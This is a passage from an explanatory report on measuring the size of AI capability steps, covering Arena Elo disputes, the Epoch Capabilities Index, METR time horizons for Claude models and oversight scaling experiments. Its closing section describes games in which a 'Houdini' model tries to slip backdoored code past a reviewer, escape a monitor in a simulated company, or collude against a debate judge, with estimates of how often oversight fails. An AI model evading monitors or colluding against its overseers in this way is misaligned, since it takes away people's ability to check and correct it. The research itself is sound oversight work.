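Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out, not because its content is better. In August 2024 Arena's founders introduced *style control* to separate the two. LMSYS (2024) lists four features that it adjusts for: the length of the answer and the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. The fit adds a term for each:

ln(odds that A beats B) = (s_A − s_B) + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + c₄x₄.

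Here s is the logarithm of a model's strength, each x is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each c measures how much that feature sways voters. The program estimates the strengths and the c's together from the votes.

Suppose a developer changes a model only by making its answers longer, and voters then choose it over the old version 55% of the time. The step between the two versions is 35 Elo points without style control and roughly zero with it. Arena reports that when it first applied style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The step from any earlier, more plainly written model to GPT-4o-mini would therefore have shrunk.

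Deciding which features count as mere style takes judgement. A competing leaderboard from Scale AI also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). Clear layout can make an answer more useful, and Arena argues that rewarding style is not wrong in principle. It worries more that good presentation can hide errors.

In July 2026 Arena therefore added an optional rating that combines votes with factual accuracy. Automated search agents checked more than 2 million claims from Arena conversations, and the model with the more accurate claims won the "factuality battle". By default, the rating gives these results 25% of the weight and human votes 75%. Votes and accuracy were only weakly correlated. As the weight on accuracy increases, GPT and Grok models mostly rise or hold steady, while Claude and Gemini models mostly fall or hold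 steady. Grok 4.1 was much less accurate than Grok 4, so the rating gap between them shrinks as the weight on accuracy increases, as it also does on expert prompts.

Replacing the human voters with AI judges would also change the pool. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do.

### The dispute over private testing

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. Singh and colleagues found 27 such models from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. They argued that a developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score gains an unfair advantage. Some versions will get lucky votes, so the highest of several measured ratings tends to be above that model's true strength.

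*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested this by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. The margins were about 20 points either way, so they did overlap, and a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable. But this also means a developer could gain several points just by submitting the same model twice and keeping the higher rating.

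The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage of their paper, but about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depended on how much the simulated versions varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

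A rough calculation supports LMArena about how much of the gain comes from luck. With 3,000 votes against equally strong rivals, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high on average. Picking the best of 10 versions would gain 100 points only if their ratings had a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than luck could produce with that many votes.

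But versions can also differ in how well they suit Arena's voters, and new votes do not remove that advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but the best model for Arena's voters may not be the best for other purposes. In April 2025 Arena said that the Llama 4 Maverick it had rated was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer (Willison, 2025). The original rating had therefore measured a step to a different model from the one Meta released. Arena then added the publicly released version and tightened its rules.

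Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data. They trained three copies of a small model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of each copy's training examples from Arena battles. An AI judge then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts.

| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
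| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

In Elo terms, the model trained on the most Arena data scored about 204 points higher than the one trained on none, but it scored slightly lower on MMLU. LMArena objected that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge is not the live leaderboard. That is a good reason not to use the result as an estimate of gains on Arena, but the experiment still shows that training on one kind of prompt can greatly improve a model's score on those prompts without improving its score on a broader test.

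### Unequal sampling and retired models

Arena did not show all models equally often. Singh and colleagues reported that in early 2025 the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the startup Reka. LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. Appearing more often makes a model's rating more precise and gives its developer more prompts to learn from, but does not by itself raise the rating.

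The two sides gave similar figures for the share of Arena's data that went to open models. LMArena gave 40.9%, and Singh and colleagues' estimates add up to 38.6%. They seemed to disagree because LMArena attributed a figure of 8.8% to the critics. Singh and colleagues' estimate of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and they estimate another 29.7% for models whose developers publish the weights but not everything else.

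Retiring models may do more to distort steps in Elo. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the mix of prompts kept changing, with the share in Russian, for example, rising from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

A simulation with four models and two kinds of task showed that retiring a model while the mix of tasks changes can distort the ratings. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind of task but only 20% of the time on the second. Battles began mostly with the first kind and shifted towards the second. If D stayed in the pool, B's later losses to it offset its early wins. If D retired halfway through, B kept the early wins and avoided the later losses, so its rating came out too high. Retiring D changed the ranking of the remaining models as well as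 the gaps between them. The simulation does not show how large the effect was on the real leaderboard.

The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes a study at MIT and IBM in which removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model. In both votes, the leader had lost to a much weaker model. Two votes can reverse the order only when the top models' scores are almost equal, so the result is better evidence that this gap was tiny than that Elo gaps are generally unstable.

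Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena depends on the trust of the developers it rates. Arena has since adopted some of the critics' proposals. In September 2025 it began marking the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena now publishes a list of retired models and typically shows public models equally often. Developers may still test several versions privately and do not have to publish the scores of those they never release.

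Arena states that reweighting keeps its scores unbiased no matter how often it shows each model, but this is true only for a given set of rivals and prompts. Comparing two capability jumps a year apart would require refitting the ratings with the same rivals and the same mix of prompts for both, and retired models can no longer answer new prompts.

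## Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on an index and on time horizons

Benchmarks saturate within months, so capability gains a year apart usually show up on different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to put those gains on one scale. It uses the scores of models tested on several benchmarks to work out how the benchmarks relate to each other.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic has not published the training compute of any of the three, so the differences between them in log-compute are unknown.

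### How the index joins benchmarks together

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind ECI. It assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. σ is the same logistic curve as in Elo. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model 2 units above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model 1 unit below it scores 27%.

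A program estimates C, D and α together by adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit can compare two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

The zero is arbitrary, as in Elo. The size of a unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every C and D while halving every α changes no prediction. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models are at 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper's units, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points.

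According to Epoch AI, a gain of 10 points on its index, ECI, should in theory be equally "impressive" whether it starts at 100 or at 140. Epoch warns that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to ECI. When the index launched, for example, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The paper's formula for the horizon in minutes, exp(3.69C − 4.58), gives nearly the same figure, since a doubling requires C to rise by ln 2 / 3.69 = 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points. Equal gains on the index therefore multiply the time horizon by the same factor, which adds more minutes when the starting score is higher.

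### The two Claude steps

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives scores for all three models on several AI research tasks. The table adds METR's time horizons. The 80% figures for the two Opus models are approximate, and METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a language model's training | 16.5 times | 34 times | 51.9 times |
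| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Forecasting time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| 50% time horizon | 293 minutes | 719 minutes | over 16 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 50 minutes | 70 minutes | 186 minutes |

On the robot, compiler and forecasting tasks, the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is clearly larger than the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.5 on two of these tasks.

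On the first task, which step is larger depends on the measure. The speedup grew by 17.5 in the first step and by 17.9 in the second, so the second is slightly larger. As ratios, the steps are 2.06 and 1.53, so the first is larger. The remaining share of the original running time fell from 6.0% to 2.9% and then to 1.9%, which makes the first step three times as large as the second.

The 50% horizon rose by 426 minutes (1.3 doublings) from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The size of the next change, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, is unknown because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 80% horizon is still below that limit. It rose by about 20 minutes (0.5 doublings) from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and then by 116 (1.4 doublings) to Mythos Preview.

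Anthropic's own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), also uses tests that the company keeps private. On AECI, the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is again larger than the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Anthropic's leading models up to Opus 4.6 follow a line that rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line. If both Opus models were close to the line, the first step was roughly 3 points and the step to Mythos Preview was roughly 8.

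Even the 50% and 80% horizons can rank models differently. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports that when METR first tested Opus 4.5, it had the highest 50% horizon published at that point, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, against 32 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Under METR's formula, the 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/α), where h is the 50% horizon and α is now the steepness of that model's own curve. Opus 4.5 had a shallower curve, so it solved more of the long tasks but was less reliable on short ones. A step limit stated in time horizons would need to specify the success rate.

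### Earlier steps in minutes, doublings and points

Epoch AI's published values also allow a comparison with earlier steps. The horizons below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the one for Opus 4.6, which is METR's first estimate of 14.5 hours, as reported in Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*. All of them predate a correction that METR made in March 2026. The index steps come from the abilities in Ho and colleagues' paper, converted into ECI points, except the last, which comes from the values that Epoch AI lists for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

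| Step | Minutes gained | Doublings | ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57 | 4.1 | 14.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 61 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 93 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 | 656 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

The step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the smallest of the four in minutes and the largest in both other units. Ranking the first three steps by minutes gives the reverse of ranking them by points.

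Doublings and points agree much better, as they should if log horizon rises linearly with ECI, but they still rank one pair of steps differently. In doublings, the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 is twice as large as the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, but in points it is smaller. This reversal could easily be noise, since Epoch AI's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 152.3 to 163.1 and the reversal would disappear if the true score were only 1.4 points above the estimate.

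If progress is measured in minutes, any step that more than doubles the horizon is larger than all earlier progress combined. As Lewis points out, the 426 minutes from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 exceed the 293 minutes that separate Opus 4.5 from a model with no ability. Measured in doublings, the same step is about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

Lewis thinks the exponential growth in time horizons may come from how people work. Psychologists find that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so if the difficulty of the tasks a model can do rose steadily, its time horizon would grow exponentially. That is a reason to measure progress in doublings rather than minutes. Doublings also depend less on who was timed. METR's own engineers did some tasks from METR's codebase about ten times as fast as the outside professionals it hired. If everyone timed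 had been ten times as fast, each gain in minutes would be a tenth as large, but the number of doublings would be the same.

### The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6

The horizon of 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 is a best guess from a small number of long tasks. METR's first estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR's suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people 8 hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

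METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates the horizon under other reasonable modelling choices. The last column below gives the step from Opus 4.5, assuming that model stays at 293 minutes. That assumption is only roughly true, although METR found that most choices affected Opus 4.6 more than other models.

| Choice | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doublings from Opus 4.5 |
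|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min | 1.3 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes count as solved | 9 h | 0.9 |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | 0.8 |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 0.6 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 0.6 |

In the second row, oddly, a model that solved more of the short tasks would get a *lower* horizon. This happens because of the logistic link function. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there count heavily against it. The program therefore fits a shallower curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper, and it crosses 50% at 9 hours instead of 12.

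METR also tried about ten other curves and fitting methods. Across these, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The method with a single slope for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

The gap between the estimates for all tasks and for private tasks came almost entirely from a few public AI research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is just good at that kind of work. Nearly all of these estimates are within METR's confidence interval, so they don't contradict each other. But a cap of one doubling per step would have stopped Opus 4.6 under the standard method and allowed it under every other choice in the table.

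### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic introduced AECI in section 2.3.6 of the Mythos Preview card to check whether AI was already speeding up its research enough to double the pace of progress. The fit covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks link Anthropic's data with Epoch AI's, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI with public ECI scores.

Anthropic looks for an acceleration by plotting AECI against time for its models that set a new company record. It picks one model as a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the period before it and another to the period after, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means AECI has been rising twice as fast since the breakpoint. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

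The low figure comes from a break at Opus 4.5, where the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. The high figure comes from a break at Opus 4.6, where it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The line after the Opus 4.6 break covers only two months, so an error of 1 point in Mythos Preview's score would change that line's slope by 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4.

Such errors are likely, because most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview and provide little information about how far its ability exceeds their difficulty. Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to check that the ratio was fairly stable. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend. Anthropic still considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection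 could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

Dividing one slope by another removes the arbitrary zero and unit, so the slope ratio would be the same despite an error in Anthropic's first chart. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, points out that the chart set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 instead of the original June version. On Epoch AI's figures, the October version is closer to GPT-5, so spreading that smaller gap over 20 points would make every step about 24% larger.

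A nonlinear change of scale changes the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one. Suppose a developer's time horizon doubles every four months for two years. The ratio is 1 in doublings, because each year has three, but 8 in minutes, because the second year adds eight times as many as the first. An acceleration on AECI is therefore evidence of faster progress only if equal AECI steps represent equal amounts of progress.

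Anthropic accepts that its trend bent upwards, but gives four reasons for thinking that AI did not double the pace of its research:

- Staff who made the key advances said in interviews that they had little help from the AI models of the time.
- The slope covers the work that went into Mythos Preview, so it could only reflect help from earlier models. The effect of Mythos Preview itself would appear later.
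- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic calculates that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large.
- Early reports that the model had made major discoveries by itself proved exaggerated when Anthropic followed them up.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic says they are also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details are commercially sensitive. All four reasons concern the cause of the bend, and none is evidence that the step was smaller than it looked.

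Ho and colleagues had suggested using the index in this way. According to their summary of the paper, the method reliably detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months in simulations. But they simulated at least 40 new models a year, whereas Anthropic's later line is based on a handful of models at most.

### From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old trend on AECI and scored 0.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the public index. The acceleration therefore did not extend to Anthropic's next general release, though nine days gave Anthropic little time to use Mythos Preview in building it.

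For Opus 4.8, Anthropic calculated AECI from 11 tests instead of 25. The same consultant had used the close relation between AECI and log time horizon to predict horizons that METR had not measured, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* repeats this with the new values. The prediction for Mythos Preview fell from 40.3 hours to 33.8, and the one for Opus 4.7 from 18.8 to 15.4. Using fewer tests therefore lowered both predictions but hardly changed the gap between the two models, which went from 1.10 doublings to 1.13.

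METR's measurement of the 80% horizon partly tests these predictions. AECI implied 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview (4.6 after the revision), and METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. However, METR tested an early version, while the AECI score was for the version Anthropic launched in April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some hacking tests. The difference between the predicted and measured horizons may therefore reflect progress during the model's development, which a step limit that compares only released models would not count.

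Later models scored much higher on the public index. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 161, and in November it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169.

| Step | ECI points | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 0.8 | 10 weeks |
| Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 | 4.7 | 8 weeks |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | 13 | 22 weeks |

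If Epoch AI is right that a one-point gain means the same anywhere on its index, the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 was almost as large as the 13.9-point step from GPT-4o to o1. Time horizons cannot confirm this because the longest task in METR's suite takes 30 hours. If the horizon doubles every 5 points, a score of 174 would correspond to a horizon of about 155 hours.

Anthropic still uses AECI to judge whether a new model is much more advanced than the last. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 was right on the trend of the Mythos models. That trend is steeper than the one before Mythos Preview, so a gain that would have been above the earlier trend can now count as normal.

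### Whether the intervals are real

Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Effective Altruism Forum, 4 August 2026) makes the most detailed case against reading the index as an interval scale. He compares ECI with IQ. Test designers convert IQ scores to fit a bell curve, so the claim that 85 to 100 is the same amount of intelligence as 130 to 145 is true by definition and is not a finding about minds. He argues that the link function sets the intervals in ECI in the same way. If α is 1, a gain from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as 1 unit and a gain from 27% to 88% counts as 3.

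METR's formula gives an exact example. It can also be written as

P(success) = h^α / (h^α + t^α).

The first version of the formula treats ln h as the model's ability, and this one treats h as the ability. They make identical predictions for every task, so METR's data can't show which is the real scale. Anyone who calls progress steady (in ln h) or exponential (in h) has therefore chosen a scale for reasons other than that data.

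Ho and colleagues tested one other link function, a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It fitted their data as well as the logistic curve did, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. An invented example with three models, F, G and H, and two benchmarks shows how the choice of function can change the steps between models.

| | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
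| First benchmark | 40% | 70% | 92% |
| Second benchmark | 30% | 60% | 88% |

Fitting both link functions by least squares gives these results.

| Link function | F to G | G to H | Largest error in a predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 1.25 units | 1.59 units | under 0.1 points |
| Straight line with limits | 28.3 points | 23.8 points | 1.1 points |

The step from G to H is 27% larger than the other step under the logistic curve but 16% smaller under the straight-line fit, which measures ability in points on the first benchmark. The logistic curve stretches scores near 100%, and H is close to the ceiling on both tests.

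With data this clean, the logistic curve's smaller errors could be a reason to prefer it, but real data are much messier. The typical error in Ho and colleagues' fit is about 10 percentage points with either link function, so we couldn't detect a difference of 1 point.

The example also shows that the objection has limits, since the two steps were close in size and no sensible curve would have made one ten times the other. Lewis considers the choice of link function a fairly minor problem. ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, and he expects other link functions to change details but not the overall pattern. But a step limit depends on those details, and the newest model is usually closest to the ceiling of most tests, as Mythos Preview was.

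### Newer and sharper benchmarks

Lewis worries more about the benchmarks changing along with the models. A benchmark with a steeper slope, α, turns the same difference in ability into a larger difference in score. When a model goes from half a unit below a test's difficulty to half a unit above it, its score rises from 38% to 62% if α is 1, and from 27% to 73% if α is 2. The fit is meant to correct for this by estimating each test's slope, but this relies on the assumption that all the tests' curves have the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched.

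Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, or about twice as steep when the fit leaves out a term that pulls slopes towards zero. Many of the newer tests cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which developers were then training their models to do. ECI began to rise faster in mid-2024, and Lewis suggests that part of this acceleration came from the index shifting towards the new models' strengths.

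Time horizons sped up at about the same time as the index, but Lewis thinks both measures have the same flaw, so their agreement may not confirm that progress sped up. METR's suite combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones. He argues that the longer tasks separate models more sharply, because one mistake in a chain of actions can spoil the result. Models were moving from the first set to the second when the acceleration appeared. If he is right, the two measures agree partly because both began to depend on how reasoning models did on reasoning tests.

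Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The steeper slopes would also appear if newer benchmarks really were sharper and the fit had corrected for it properly. Old, easy tests may also have shallow fitted slopes because most models in the data score near the maximum on them. Epoch AI checked the acceleration against a subset of mathematics benchmarks and found it there too, but not on WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks. He notes that WeirdML has a relatively shallow slope, as his explanation would predict, but one benchmark is weak evidence.

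Epoch AI defends the index mainly on practical grounds. The index takes few resources to produce because it reuses existing results, and it ranks models much as experienced users do. It also predicts time horizons, which were not used to fit it. A straight line from ability to log time horizon explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped random groups of benchmarks, the estimated yearly rate of progress was between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases, around their main estimate of 0.55.

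These checks support the ranking and the long-run trend better than they support individual steps. ECI and time horizons both rely on a logistic curve and would be distorted in similar ways if that curve were wrong, so the link between them is weaker evidence for equal intervals than it looks. Ho and colleagues also estimated models' abilities separately from benchmarks that developers advertise and from ones they don't. The advertised benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher on average. That difference was not statistically significant, but it equals about 3 ECI points, almost as much as the step from o3 to GPT-5.

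Many users were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the paper's index makes the later step larger, at 0.99 units against 0.61. Lewis estimates that it was about 30 times as large in minutes of time horizon. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, or that the estimate for GPT-3 is poor because few benchmarks cover it. Lewis replies that the index's intervals come from its assumptions, so there is no reason to expect them to match anyone's impressions.

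Psychologists have two standard ways to handle this problem, but Lewis thinks neither gives a true scale of ability. One is to use only tests with equal slopes. A step of a given size then changes the log-odds of success by the same amount on every test, but the scale still measures only how well a model answers those questions. The other is to drop the assumption that all the curves have the same shape, which makes it possible to rank the models but not to measure the size of the steps between them.

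## Oversight experiments that state the step in Elo or in compute

A step limit is meant to keep the old model able to check the new one, so one way to choose its unit is to pair weaker models with stronger ones and measure how often the checking works. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) did this and measured the gap between models in Elo, so it comes closest so far to a measured step limit. Earlier experiments at OpenAI measured the gap in training compute.

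### Oversight as a game

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker model, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model's Chatbot Arena rating serves as its *general Elo*, a stand-in for overall ability. Each model also gets two game ratings, one as Guard and one as Houdini. The usual Elo formula converts the gap between the Guard's Guard rating and its opponent's Houdini rating into the Guard's chance of winning.

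A line with a plateau at each end links general Elo, g, to skill at the game:

- skill = E₁ when g is below g₁
- skill = E₁ + m(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- skill = E₂ when g is above g₂

Below a general Elo of g₁, a model is too weak to play properly, and above g₂ it already plays as well as the game allows. In between, each point of general Elo adds m points of skill at the game. All three parts of this curve appeared in a simple counting game in which models wrote programs that played each other. Some of the weaker models were off the curve, possibly because Arena ratings reflect what people like as well as ability.

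The main experiments used four games. In Debate, a judge reads two models' arguments for opposite sides of a question and decides which side is correct. In Mafia, a group tries to identify its one hidden opponent. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer checks whether a program contains a hidden fault. In Wargames, a monitor tries to contain an AI system in a simulated company. The last column below gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the target model is 400 points above the starting Guard in general Elo.

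| Game | Effect of higher general Elo | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

Debate and Wargames have similar slopes but very different success rates, because success also depends on which side starts ahead. According to the researchers' summary post, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, success falls close to zero at a gap of around 1,000 points.

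Debate's 51.7% success rate is less encouraging than it looks because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, as Engels and colleagues point out, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. If the figure comes from a single step, rescaling it so that guessing scores zero gives 3.4%, which moves Debate from the highest success rate of the four games to the lowest.

All four numbers are extrapolations. The tested models had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. The researchers also list several limits of their own:

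- The games are much simpler than real oversight.
- The models acted as adversaries only because a prompt told them to.
- The version of Debate assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other and do not cooperate against the judge.

A game rating can also mix different skills. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of their programs worked. The Guards caught working programs at the same rate whichever model wrote them. The steep Houdini slope in that game therefore seems to measure programming ability more than ability to evade review.

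Another weakness of the framework is that it uses Arena ratings to measure general ability. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 have the same text rating, so the step between them would count as zero, although Fable 5 scores 5.5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Chains of overseers

If the target is too far above the Guard, the Guard can oversee an intermediate model, which then oversees the next one, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the steps' success rates.

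The arithmetic is simplest when both slopes are 1. Let A be the Guard's advantage, meaning the number of points by which a Guard outrates a Houdini of equal general ability. A step of d points then succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((d − A)/400)). If n equal steps cross a total gap of D points, the whole chain succeeds with probability

P(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n).

More steps make each one safer but add another chance to fail. When A is large, the chance that a step fails is about 10^((D/n − A)/400), and the chance that the chain fails is about n times that. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the best number of steps:

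n = D × ln(10)/400.

That is one step per 174 Elo points, or about nine steps (8.6) for a gap of 1,500 points. As long as the advantage A is large, it affects how often the chain works but not how many steps to take.

Now suppose the gap is 400 points and the Guard's advantage is also 400.

| Plan | Success of each step | Success of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 400 points | 50.0% | 50.0% |
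| Two steps of 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| Three steps of 133 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| Four steps of 100 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| Steps of 100 and 300 | 84.9% and 64.0% | 54.3% |
| Steps of 20 and 380 | 89.9% and 52.9% | 47.5% |

The formula gives 2.3 steps, and the best whole number is two. Ten steps of 40 points would succeed only 31% of the time, so a very strict limit on step size could be worse than using no intermediate models.

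Smaller steps help only if the Guard has an advantage. With A = 0 and the same 400-point gap, one step succeeds 9.1% of the time and two equal steps succeed 5.8% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best in this case, and in their simulations it also seemed best whenever Houdini had the advantage. In Backdoor Code, the Guards start with an advantage but lose it as models get stronger. Two steps are best in a middle range, and one step is best again beyond it. Intermediate models also don't help if the starting Guard is already on the upper plateau, since a stronger model would be no better as a Guard.

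These calculations treat the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues tested only single steps. In a real chain, a flaw that one overseer misses could make the next overseer less reliable. The risk also grows with the number of chains. If each chain had a 10% chance of failing and any failure were permanent, the chance of avoiding failure would drop below half after seven chains.

### Equal steps in Elo and in log-compute

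When both slopes are 1, equal steps in Elo are the best way to divide a gap into a given number of steps. Lengthening one step and shortening another by the same amount always loses more on the long step than it gains on the short one.

Steps of equal log-compute may not be equal in Elo. Suppose a hundredfold increase in training compute adds 400 Arena points, 100 from the first tenfold increase and 300 from the second. If a developer puts the intermediate model halfway in log-compute, the chain succeeds 54.3% of the time, compared with 57.7% for two steps of 200 points. If the first tenfold increase added only 20 points, the halfway model would make the chain less reliable than a single step.

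A linear change of scale has no such effect. If every general rating doubles, the 400-point gap becomes 800 and both slopes become ½, but the same model is still halfway and every win rate is unchanged. When both slopes equal m, the best number of steps across a gap of D is m × D × ln(10)/400, which doesn't change when D doubles and m halves. Elo and log-compute would likewise pick the same intermediate agents on the straight part of Jones's curve for Hex.

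A nonlinear change of scale leaves win rates the same but changes which model counts as halfway between two others. A developer who could test every possible chain of models and choose the most reliable would make the same choice on any scale. The scale matters when a rule requires equal steps or sets one maximum size for every step.

Even where the line is straight, its slope determines how much compute a 174-point step allows. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how AI agents use computation during a task, uses a reference slope of 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, the gain expected from independent repeated attempts. At that slope, 174 points corresponds to 2.7 times the compute. At the 500 points that Jones measured for training compute in Hex, it corresponds to 2.2 times. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 11.5 times the compute of GPT-4o, and OpenAI's testers preferred it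 by about 50 to 95 points, so a 174-point step at that rate would take roughly 90 times the compute or more. The three slopes come from different tasks and rating pools, so none gives a reliable conversion, but they show how much two versions of the "same" limit could differ.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

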